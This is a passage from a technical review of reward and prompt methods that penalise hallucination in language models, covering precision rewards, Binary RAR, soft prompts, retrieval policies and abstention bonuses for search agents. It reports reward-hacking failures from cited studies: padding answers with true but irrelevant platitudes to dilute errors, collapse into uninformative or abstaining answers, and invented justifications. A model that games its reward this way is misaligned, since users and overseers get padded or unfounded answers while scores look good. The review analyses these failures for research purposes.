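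The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and makes 15 more supported claims per answer than the original model, but GPT-4o preferred the original's answers 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model's answers contained more general statements that were true but less pertinent. Adding the relevance term to the precision term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

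The main model was trained for precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero, yet it wrote 23% more supported claims than the original model. The paper warns that precision rewards shorten answers, but the model trained on precision alone also wrote more supported claims, so in this experiment the harm came mainly from padding rather than from shortening.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs chosen for their difference in precision. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the headline model's, but its win rate was 37.8%. Much of that gap comes from the relevance term, which was not used to choose the DPO pairs. The fairer comparison is with the model trained online for precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%.

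The researchers used different judge and claim-checking models in testing than in training, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting one particular model. But training and testing both relied on VeriScore's procedure, and no humans checked the results. The original VeriScore was also slow, taking about two minutes per response, so the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs.

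### A reward for coverage

Another way to value content is to list in advance the facts a good answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers to each training question from the base model and check their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist. During training, the model is rewarded for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A small truthfulness model also scores every claim in the answer, and the average score is part of the reward. Platitudes can still raise that average, but they don't help the model cover the checklist.

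The experiment below varied the weights of these parts on Qwen2.5-14B. Recall measures how much supported content the answers contain on the LongWiki test. The two win rates come from other question sets, LongFact and Factory.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.661 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
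| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the highest FActScore, but recall fell by almost half, and on Factory the judge preferred the base model's answers about 85% of the time. Adding the checklist restored recall but lowered FActScore by 8 points. The high win rates overstate the improvement because they are measured against a base model that had no training in following instructions.

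A simpler method, adding a reward for the number of claims to the FActScore reward, also worked. Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned reasoning model. Training it with FActScore as the only reward gave win rates of about 30% on both sets. Adding the claim-count reward gave 70.3% and 61.5%, and the full method gave 79.3% and 66.5%.

The checklist also makes training faster because all searches happen beforehand. Computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, though preparation took about 20 hours. But the checklist contains only facts that appeared in one of the base model's eight samples, so answers get no credit for other facts, however important.

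### A penalty that depends on answer quality

Dou and colleagues were concerned that a hallucination penalty would make a medical model too cautious to learn difficult reasoning. They score each answer against a list of clinical criteria, which gives a task reward between 0 and 1, and apply the penalty in full only when that reward is high:

R = R_task − g(R_task) · s

g(R_task) = σ(10 · (R_task − 0.85)/0.2)

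Here s is the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker marked as refuted or uncertain. The paper's "soft gate", g, is below 0.01 when the task reward is under 0.75 and above 0.99 when the reward is over 0.95. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for answers in which 5% or 20% of the claims fail the check.

| Task reward | Gate | Total reward, s = 5% | Total reward, s = 20% |
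|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.800 |

The formula barely penalises a weak answer for its false claims, which seems risky in medicine. Also, if 20% of an answer's claims fail the check, raising its score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward, because the penalty grows faster than the task reward. This happens whenever more than 8% of the claims fail. In the finished model about 4.5% of claims failed, so the problem would mainly affect answers with more errors than usual.

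To prevent dilution, Dou and colleagues group claims that have nearly the same meaning, count each group once, and weight each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the response. Grouping stops a model from gaining by repeating one truth in different words. The weighting probably does little against padding, since a platitude that fills its own sentence closely resembles that sentence and gets a high weight. Twenty different platitudes would still dilute three errors, so a model could still benefit from adding them if the clinical criteria don't penalise irrelevant text.

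Training with this reward lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate experiment, a fixed penalty reduced hallucination by about as much but, according to the paper, severely damaged reasoning. The setups being compared differed in both the gate and the treatment of claims, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

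To keep up with training, the checker also gave a new claim the verdict of an earlier one if the two were close in meaning, which cut the number of searches by about 85%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that two claims with slightly different drug doses may count as the same claim. The penalty could then miss a wrong dose, which is one of the most important errors to catch in medicine.

### Rewards for individual sentences

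All the rewards above give one number to the whole response, so the update treats its true and false sentences alike. Li and Ng use their verifier's sentence scores in the reward and also to set the direction of the update for each sentence. If the response has an advantage of A, the tokens of a supported sentence get +|A|, those of a contradicted sentence get −|A|, and those of other sentences keep A. The update therefore makes a supported sentence more likely even when the response has an advantage of −0.9.

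This weakens dilution because adding twenty true sentences no longer changes the sign of the update on a false one. However, every supported sentence gets a positive update, even a platitude. The form of GRPO that Li and Ng use also divides each response's update by its length, so for the same |A|, each token in an answer three times as long gets a third of the update. In their experiment, responses stayed about as long as with ordinary GRPO, so the model does not seem to have exploited this.

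After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 questions that require several facts and 8,000 mathematics problems, 58.4% of its answers on TruthfulQA were truthful, up from 38.2%. On HaluEval, it picked the correct one of two answers 83.0% of the time, up from 48.0%. Neither test involves long answers, so these results are evidence about the effect of checking the reasoning, not about how to grade something like a biography.

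Another group found a much smaller benefit. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base as a baseline for their own. The model scored 54.3% on HaluEval, against 51.1% with ordinary GRPO, but did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, at 18.7% against 19.6%. Averaged over seven tests, including mathematics, the two methods were almost equal, at 43.9 and 43.8. These results suggest that the large gains may not carry over to other models. They do not refute the original result, because the base model was different and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

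Hu and colleagues score each reasoning step by whether the other sampled responses agree with it, so they need no outside evidence. They do this because in nearly 70% of the reasoning errors they classified, the model gave the right fact when asked about it separately. In such cases, other samples may well contain the right fact. But if most samples repeat the same mistake, this method can reward it.

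### Binary RAR

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. The method has three stages:

1. Before training, the researchers select real user requests that call for facts. They search Google using a reference response to each request and store up to ten web pages. They discard requests with fewer than three.
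2. During training, a search program picks the eight stored passages, of up to 512 tokens each, that best match the model's response.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the request, the response and the passages together. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it does not.

Training was two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because there is no separate step for extracting claims. The test is also more lenient than the all-or-nothing label described above, because a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict doesn't lower the reward. As a result, fewer groups should have every answer score 0. But an invented detail about an obscure person can pass if no stored page mentions it.

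The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B using GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL penalty. They compared the result with fine-tuning on the most accurate of eight sampled responses, with DPO on pairs that differed in accuracy but had similar lengths, and with GRPO using two other rewards, a general quality score from a language model and the share of supported claims according to VeriScore.

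The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form column gives the share of claims judged false, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about people, places and other subjects. The short-form column gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate from an automatic judge, and the last column averages it with nine other tests of general ability.

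| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate in both columns and lost less than one point on AlpacaEval, while VeriScore lost 12.5. In long answers, Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore came almost entirely from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%), and the two were nearly level on the other set (29.2% against 29.5%). On Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR's lead in long answers was larger (37.7% against 46.9%), but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score much less, from 41.7 to 38.4, while Binary RAR raised it to 43.0.

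Optimising for the quality score made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in a response raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training a model on such a score therefore penalises false statements very little.

#### What the model leaves out

Training cut the number of claims per biography by more than half, removing about 16 false claims but only 0.2 correct ones. Shortening the answers at random would have removed almost five correct claims. The researchers checked whether evidence supported each claim, a stricter test than the one used in training, so the model did not simply replace contradicted claims with unverifiable ones.

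It also learned to abstain on short questions, although the reward has no special term for abstention. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the share of each type of answer changed as follows. The shares before training are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and hallucination.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
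| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

PopQA contains questions about entities of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The model lost about one correct answer for every 18 errors it avoided on PopQA, and roughly one for every five on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA), so the model had retained the facts it declined to state.

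#### Why the answers are not empty

A correct answer, an abstention and an empty answer can all earn a reward of 1. In the threshold formula for short answers, giving abstention the same reward as a correct answer puts the threshold at 1, so any preference for answering has to come from the KL penalty rather than the reward.

In the formula for the best possible model, which DPO also uses, a KL weight of β multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by exp(1/β). The researchers set β to 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰. The ideal result is therefore the original model with its failing answers removed. The passing answers keep their relative proportions, so a model that usually writes detailed answers continues to do so when those answers pass.

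Long answers still become rarer because fewer of them pass. Suppose the original model writes 30 claims in 90% of its answers and 5 claims in the other 10%, and an answer fails if any claim is false. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, short answers make up 29% of those that pass. If each claim is 70% likely to be true, they make up more than 99%. The ideal model writes briefly about subjects it knows poorly and at length about those it knows well, which is roughly what a user would want.

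Training does not always reach this ideal. In a test of different KL weights, the model trained at β = 0.001 learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell, while at β = 0.003 it remained informative. The ideal model is nearly the same at both values, so the difference probably comes from how training proceeds. If collapsing into brief answers produces a KL divergence of 50, the penalty is 0.05 at the lower weight and 0.15 at the higher one, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Noise in the updates can easily hide the smaller penalty. The main Qwen3-8B run used the lower weight without such a collapse, so the safe value seems to vary between models or runs.

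#### Early stopping

The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of the general benchmarks, then reported results on those same benchmarks. This weakens the claim that Binary RAR preserves general ability. One checkpoint hallucinated less with nearly unchanged scores, but the scores might have fallen with further training. The losses could also be larger on benchmarks that weren't used to decide when to stop.

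The comparison with VeriScore is still informative because the same rule applied to it. The VeriScore runs ended after about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for most others, to limit the damage. AlpacaEval had still dropped by 23%, well past the 10% limit, so the rule does not seem to have constrained the two methods equally.

### Binary or continuous?

The Binary RAR paper argues that a continuous score encourages reward hacking because a model can earn partial credit by changing its style. It tests this with three other rewards: a VeriScore result converted to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the verifier used for Binary RAR. All three lowered the AlpacaEval score.

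The comparison with the rating provides the strongest support for a binary reward, because the verifier read the whole response in both cases and the main difference was the scale. The converted VeriScore result is evidence against it, because that reward was also binary but led to worse answers. An answer passes under that reward if half of its claims are supported, so a model can still pass by padding. Failing the whole answer for one error may matter more than limiting the reward to two values.

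Other experiments show that a continuous reward doesn't have to make answers worse. Chen and colleagues' reward for precision and relevance raised precision by 23 points and kept the win rate above 50%, and the checklist method improved accuracy and win rates. The VeriScore reward that did so badly against Binary RAR appears to have scored only precision, and rewarding precision alone also lowered the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues compared only continuous rewards.

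None of these papers compares Binary RAR with a continuous reward that includes relevance or coverage on the same model. Their win rates come from different models, questions and judges, so comparing them across papers would not show which reward works better. The evidence does count against rewarding precision alone. Binary RAR is simpler and needs fewer calls to a verifier, but it depends on the KL penalty and careful stopping to keep answers informative. A relevance or coverage term rewards useful content directly, but it requires another judge or checklist that the model might learn to exploit.

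## Can the penalty train what the model is prompted with and what it retrieves?

A developer can leave a model's weights unchanged and use the penalty to train what the model reads before it answers. This may be the system message (the standing instructions that come before every user's question) or the documents that a search step supplies.

### Prompts made of trainable vectors

A system message consists of words, so gradient descent cannot change it in small steps. But the model turns each token into an embedding before doing anything else, and its output probabilities vary smoothly with those embeddings. A soft prompt is a short run of extra vectors that a developer inserts among them. The vectors don't have to match any real words. If P stands for the vectors, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, one training step is

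P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P

Backpropagation runs through the whole frozen model to reach the vectors P, but training changes only P. Deleting P restores the original model. Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input, while prefix tuning, in its original 2021 form, adds them at every layer.

### SynTra

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used a soft prompt to get around the cost of judging hallucinations. Their method, SynTra, trains on an artificial task that a simple program can check. The model reads a list of random names and must return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name that is not on the list is a closed-domain hallucination. The researchers generated 100,000 such prompts and trained vectors appended to the system message with

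L = α · cross-entropy on the correct list + (1 − α) · KL on reference prompts

The instructions fix the order and format of the names, so each prompt has only one correct output. The first term raises the probability of that output, so it serves as a surrogate for the hallucination label and penalizes invented names only indirectly. The second term keeps the model's answers to 50,000 reading-comprehension prompts close to those it gave with the original message. The value used, α = 0.5, gives the two terms equal weight and corresponds to λ = 1.

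The models were Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion parameters. Before training, both returned the exact list less than 1% of the time, and less than 17% of their outputs were free of invented names. The researchers then tested the trained message on three realistic tasks: answering web queries from ten retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 counted a response as hallucinated if it found any unsupported content. The table gives the share of hallucinated responses. All the training runs included the reference term.

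| | Web answers | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca, trained message | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca, all weights trained | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna, original | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna, trained message | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna, all weights trained | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

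Most of Orca's average improvement comes from the clinical reports. The differences on its other two tasks are about 2 points, with a standard error of at least 0.9 points on each rate, so they could be due to chance. Vicuna improved less, and its rate on meetings went up. The researchers had tuned the training settings only on Orca.

Jones and colleagues counted medical terms in the clinical reports to check whether the models were simply leaving out details. For Orca, terms absent from the conversation fell from 9.9 to 8.0 per report, while terms present in it hardly changed (17.2 to 16.9). For Vicuna, absent terms fell from 9.4 to 6.3, but present terms also fell, from 17.6 to 15.0, so part of Vicuna's gain came from leaving out details.

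#### Why the message transfers

On the names task itself, training all the weights worked better than training the system message, but it made Orca worse on the realistic tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest that a system message works like a general instruction, whereas full training also picks up accidental features of the artificial task. One feature they identified is that correct name lists never contain a line break, so a model may learn to avoid line breaks and stop after writing "The items are:". The reference term reduces this problem. Without it, Vicuna's trained message raised the hallucination rate on clinical reports to 83.1%.

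They do not know which properties of a synthetic task make it useful. Two earlier attempts, reversing the words of a sentence and interleaving two sentences, produced many errors, but few looked like hallucinations. The names task rewards copying from the prompt, which may be why it helped most with reports that must include many details from a conversation. There is little reason to expect it to help with open-domain questions, where the prompt contains nothing to copy.

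Later work suggests that useful transfer does not require frozen weights. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on fictional, template-based questions improved performance on real multi-step questions, even though the two sets shared no facts. That result concerns reasoning, not hallucination. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) combines synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, which was SynTra's original goal.

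### A soft prompt with an explicit penalty

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, put a hallucination penalty directly into the loss for a soft prompt. For each question they had a true answer, a hallucinated answer and an abstention, and they minimised

L = (1 − μ) · CE(abstention) + μ · CE(true) − λ · CE(hallucinated) + β · KL

CE is the average cross-entropy per token, and the KL term compares the model with and without the soft prompt. The third term applies gradient ascent to the hallucinated answer, with λ = 1 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. μ starts at 0.4 and rises gradually during training, so the model first learns to abstain and then to answer. A second loss, on 27,000 true answers to trivia questions, protects factual recall. For Gemma, the method trains about 1.2 million parameters, equal to 0.009% of the model's parameter count.

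GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, without and with the soft prompt.

| Test set | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 58.0% → 55.0% | 59.7% → 60.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 67.7% → 65.9% | 76.5% → 71.4% |
| WebQuestions | 40.0% → 37.3% | 52.0% → 41.3% |
| MedHallu | 62.0% → 57.7% | 67.3% → 64.3% |
| SimpleQA | 87.2% → 86.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |

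Apart from Llama on WebQuestions, the changes are small. The paper reports a sample of 500 questions for most sets, but most of the percentages are only possible with 300, so a difference of three points is nine answers. Llama's abstention rate also fell, from 6.3% to 1.3% on HaluEval and from 2.7% to 0.7% on SimpleQA. The schedule may explain this, because μ reaches 1 for Llama about 70% of the way through training, after which the loss no longer rewards abstention. Simply telling Llama to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know lowered its hallucination rate on MedHallu much further, to 47.3%, though correct answers fell from 22.0% to 15.3%.

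It is also unclear whether the penalty contributed. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed the entire loss shown above, Gemma's rate on TruthfulQA was 70.0% instead of 65.9%, a difference of nine questions. This also removed the training on abstentions and true answers, and the paper includes no test that sets only λ to zero.

### Prompts optimised as text

A developer can instead keep the prompt as ordinary text and search for better wording. This needs no surrogate loss, because a program can score each candidate prompt by its accuracy minus λ times its hallucination rate on a set of questions. It also works with models whose weights are not public.

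*Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy Based Declarative Learning* (2026) uses DSPy, a framework that revises prompts automatically. Detectors flag unsupported statements in the output, and the system adjusts the prompt and tries again. *POaaS* (2026) edits each user's prompt before a small on-device model answers it, for example by correcting errors or clarifying a vague request. According to the paper, far less research addresses hallucination before the model answers than afterward.

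Measured scores can mislead a developer who compares many prompts. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true hallucination rate of 20%, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 questions. The lowest measured rate will average about 15%, purely by chance. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) optimised prompts for detecting hallucinations and found that optimisation clearly helped, but no single optimisation target was consistently best on both the validation and the test data.

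Text prompts have an advantage over trained vectors because people can read them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes an intermediate method that computes the gradient at the real token nearest to each trained vector, then applies that gradient to the vector. The nearest real tokens form a prompt that a person can type. The method resembles the straight-through trick for sampled tokens.

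### Retrieval as a policy

No prompt can supply a fact that the model never learned. A system with a search tool can find it, but has to decide whether to search, what to ask and which of the returned passages to keep. A retrieval policy is a learned rule for these choices. With a hallucination penalty, its objective is to maximise

J = E[Q] − λ · E[h] − c · E[n]

Q is the quality of the answer, h is its hallucination label, n is the number of searches and c is the penalty for each search. In the invented example below, Q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is 0.10.

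| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | J at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 70% | 30% | 0% | **0.70** | 0.40 | −0.80 | −1.70 |
| Search once | 72% | 10% | 18% | 0.62 | **0.52** | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Search twice | 73% | 8% | 19% | 0.53 | 0.45 | **0.13** | −0.11 |
| Abstain at once | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

One search raises accuracy by only 2 points, a gain of 0.02, while the objective deducts 0.10 for searching. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the objective would therefore train the system to answer from memory. But the search also prevents 20 wrong answers in every 100, so it is worthwhile when 0.02 + 0.20λ exceeds 0.10, or when λ is above 0.4. A second search is worthwhile only above λ = 4.5. Raising the penalty further eventually discourages searching. At λ = 8, the risk of a wrong answer is too high even after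 two searches, so the best policy is to abstain without searching.

The example assumes that h records whether an answer is true. A closed-domain label can give a retrieval policy the wrong incentive, because the policy chooses the documents that the judge uses. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the retrieved text. Scores ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across retrieval methods, but rose to 0.978 when the model received no documents. Without documents there was nothing to contradict, so a penalty based on that measure would train a system to retrieve nothing.

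Retrieval does not remove the need for a penalty either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. It adds that a false claim from one step can enter the next query and spread.

### Training the choice of passages

Choosing a passage is a discrete step, like choosing a token, and one way to train it is to sum over the possible choices. Suppose the system reads one passage, choosing passage d with probability p_d, and hallucinates with probability H_d after reading it. The overall hallucination rate is H = Σ p_d H_d, and its gradient with respect to passage d's retrieval score is p_d(H_d − H), the same formula as for answers. If two passages are equally likely and lead to hallucinations 10% and 50% of the time, H is 0.30 and the gradients are −0.10 and +0.10, so training favours the first passage.

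Zamani and Bendersky (2024), in *Stochastic RAG*, object that real systems usually read several passages together, while this sum treats each one separately. Summing over whole lists is impractical, since there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order five passages out of 100. They sample lists instead. Their program adds random Gumbel noise to each passage's score and keeps the k highest, which is equivalent to drawing passages one by one without replacement:

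p(d₁, …, d_k) = Π_i p(dᵢ) / (1 − p(d₁) − … − p(dᵢ₋₁))

Gradients then pass back through this choice by the straight-through method.

The training objective is the expected value of a utility U between 0 and 1. Every 10,000 steps, the current model generates 100 likely outputs for each upcoming question, and the program keeps ten, including the reference answer. The judge can score those ten in advance, so it doesn't have to be differentiable or run at every step. A developer could therefore use a hallucination penalty by setting U to 1 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

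Zamani and Bendersky instead used a utility that gave credit for an answer only if the system had also retrieved the right source documents. With a 3-billion-parameter model, scores on seven tasks rose by 0.3 to 3.0 points, for example from 51.1 to 53.0 on NaturalQuestions. A system can score lower either by hallucinating or by abstaining, so the scores do not show whether hallucination fell. *Gumbel Reranking* (2025) also uses a relaxation to train passage selection for accuracy.

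### Reinforcement learning on searches

A relaxed choice of passages does not train the model to word a query or decide when to search. Search agents, models that write their own queries and read the results before continuing, usually learn both through reinforcement learning. They are typically rewarded only for the final answer, which can make hallucination worse.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search with a correctness reward. On 80 questions, correct answers rose from 41% to 51%, but wrong answers also rose from 40% to 45%, because abstentions fell from 19% to under 4%. The increase in wrong answers is only about four questions, though the fall in abstentions is clearer. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a related problem in medical agents, which give the right answer with invented justifications. Its measure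 of fabrication rose from 16.5% to 31.8% during training on outcomes alone.

Few studies of search agents subtract an explicit hallucination term, though Jia and colleagues do so with the detector score described earlier. Most give a bonus for abstaining, which is equivalent for complete answers. A reward of 1 for a correct answer, *r* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer produces the same preferences as +1, 0 and −λ with λ = *r*/(1 − *r*).

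#### When a small bonus stops the agent from answering

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such bonuses on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO and a Wikipedia search tool. Some runs started from the ordinary model, and others from one first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows results as shares of all questions, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions.

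| Start of training | Bonus for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary model | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary model | adaptive | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| After imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| After imitation | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| After imitation | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| After imitation | adaptive | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

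A bonus of 0.05 corresponds to λ of about 0.05, so the agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but it almost always abstained. This is probably because GRPO's scaling cancels the size of the bonus in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and an agent that has not yet learned to search produces many such groups. The researchers had also removed the KL penalty, which might have countered the shift toward abstaining.

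The adaptive bonus is 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on the question before this training and γ is a setting (0.2 in the table). If p were exactly the chance of being right, the agent should answer when p is above about 0.25. A second term lowers the bonus, below zero if necessary, whenever the agent abstains more often than expected. A negative bonus makes abstaining worse than a wrong answer, so training then discourages abstention even in a group with no correct answers.

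After imitation, the adaptive bonus and the fixed bonus of 0.2 gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the adaptive bonus kept 4 more correct answers in 100. The table uses the value of γ with the best overall balance, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that tying the bonus to past success could make an agent refuse more questions about minority cultures and other subjects that models know poorly.

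#### Waiting before rewarding abstention

Liu and colleagues give a bonus of 0.5 for abstaining only if none of the eight attempts at a question is correct. Early in training they turn this bonus off unless abstentions fall below 5%, so that the agent first learns to search. Later they apply it fully, except on questions where the attempts still produce many different answers.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 36% of questions incorrectly when trained with this method, compared with 48% with ordinary GRPO. These rates are averages over four test sets, calculated from the published accuracy and precision figures. Correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. The timing of the bonus matters, because on a 3-billion-parameter model an unconditional bonus of 0.5 led to abstention on 53.1% of questions and 30.6% accuracy, compared with 16.8% and 44.8% with the full method.

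To see whether the agent abstained on the right questions, the researchers gave the questions it declined to the agent trained with ordinary GRPO. That agent failed on 76.7% of them, compared with about 48% of questions overall. The abstentions were therefore selective, although nearly a quarter were on questions that a similar agent could answer.

#### Rewarding use of the evidence

Checking only the final answer doesn't reveal when a correct answer has invented support. *MedAgent-R1* therefore bases its reward on whether an entailment model judges that the evidence supports the justification. Fabrication fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. According to the paper, the entailment model may miss subtler faults such as omitted caveats, and a justification can match the evidence without having influenced the decision.

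Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, avoid a separate judge for this purpose by comparing the answer's probability with and without the supporting documents:

reward = log p(y | question, evidence) − log p(y | question)

If the documents raise the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39. If the probability was already 0.90 and the documents raise it to 0.95, the reward is only 0.05. The reward measures how much the answer depends on the documents, so a false statement copied from a bad passage can score well. Tan and colleagues warn that a model judging itself without outside feedback can accumulate hallucinations. They also test combining the reward with one for correctness.

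Zhang and colleagues train the choice of passages by adding a reward for citing documents that contain every step needed for the answer and a penalty for irrelevant citations. This gives the agent credit for finding good evidence even when its final answer is wrong.

#### Charging for searches

The last term of the objective, the penalty for searching, can also cause problems. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained only for correct answers searched on nearly every question within 50 training steps, and that eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty per search reduced the excess searching, but the agent then skipped searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250.

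One method has the agent attempt each question both with and without search. If it succeeds often enough without search, every search reduces its reward. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. The penalty is applied late in training and only to correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 48.7% accuracy over seven test sets with 0.97 searches per question, while the most accurate competing method averaged 49.8% with 2.19.

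These figures do not separate wrong answers from abstentions, and the reward has no hallucination penalty. In the worked example, the model was right 70% of the time from memory. Depending on the success threshold, Tang and colleagues' rule could classify that question as needing no search and penalize the agent for searching. Learning to skip the search would be right at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 the agent would be trained to skip a search that prevents two thirds of its errors.

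## Can the penalty train the decoding rule?

A developer can also train the decoding rule, which turns the model's token probabilities into a choice of token, without changing the model or its prompt. A hallucination penalty can train a controller that adjusts how random this choice is. But changing the randomness cannot make the right token more probable than a wrong one that the model ranks higher. Reversing that order requires a detector or some other signal of which token is wrong.

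### Temperature and top-p

Unlike greedy decoding, top-p sampling involves chance. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026) describes it as a random draw from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

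p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_k p(k)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives the wrong year, "2002", a probability of 0.6 and the right one, "2001", a probability of 0.4.

| Setting | "2002" (wrong) | "2001" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Top-p with p = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Halving the temperature makes the error more likely. Raising it helps a little, but no temperature makes "2001" more likely than the wrong year, and in a real vocabulary a high temperature also makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely. Top-p removes the least probable tokens first, so it discards the right year before the wrong one. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that greedy decoding, low temperatures and beam search (which extends several probable partial answers at once) can all entrench a likely but false output.

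The effect of a penalty on the temperature follows from a short calculation. Write s for 1/T, z_v for the logit of token v, z̄ for the average logit weighted by probability, and h_v for the token's hallucination label. The hallucination rate at this token then changes with s by

dH/ds = Σ_v p_v h_v (z_v − z̄)

This is positive when the hallucinated tokens have above-average logits, so the penalty raises the temperature where the model favours an error and lowers it where the model favours the truth. A controller could also influence later text. For instance, more randomness at the start of an answer might lead to "I don't know" more often, though it would also make other openings more likely.

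### A controller for a frozen model

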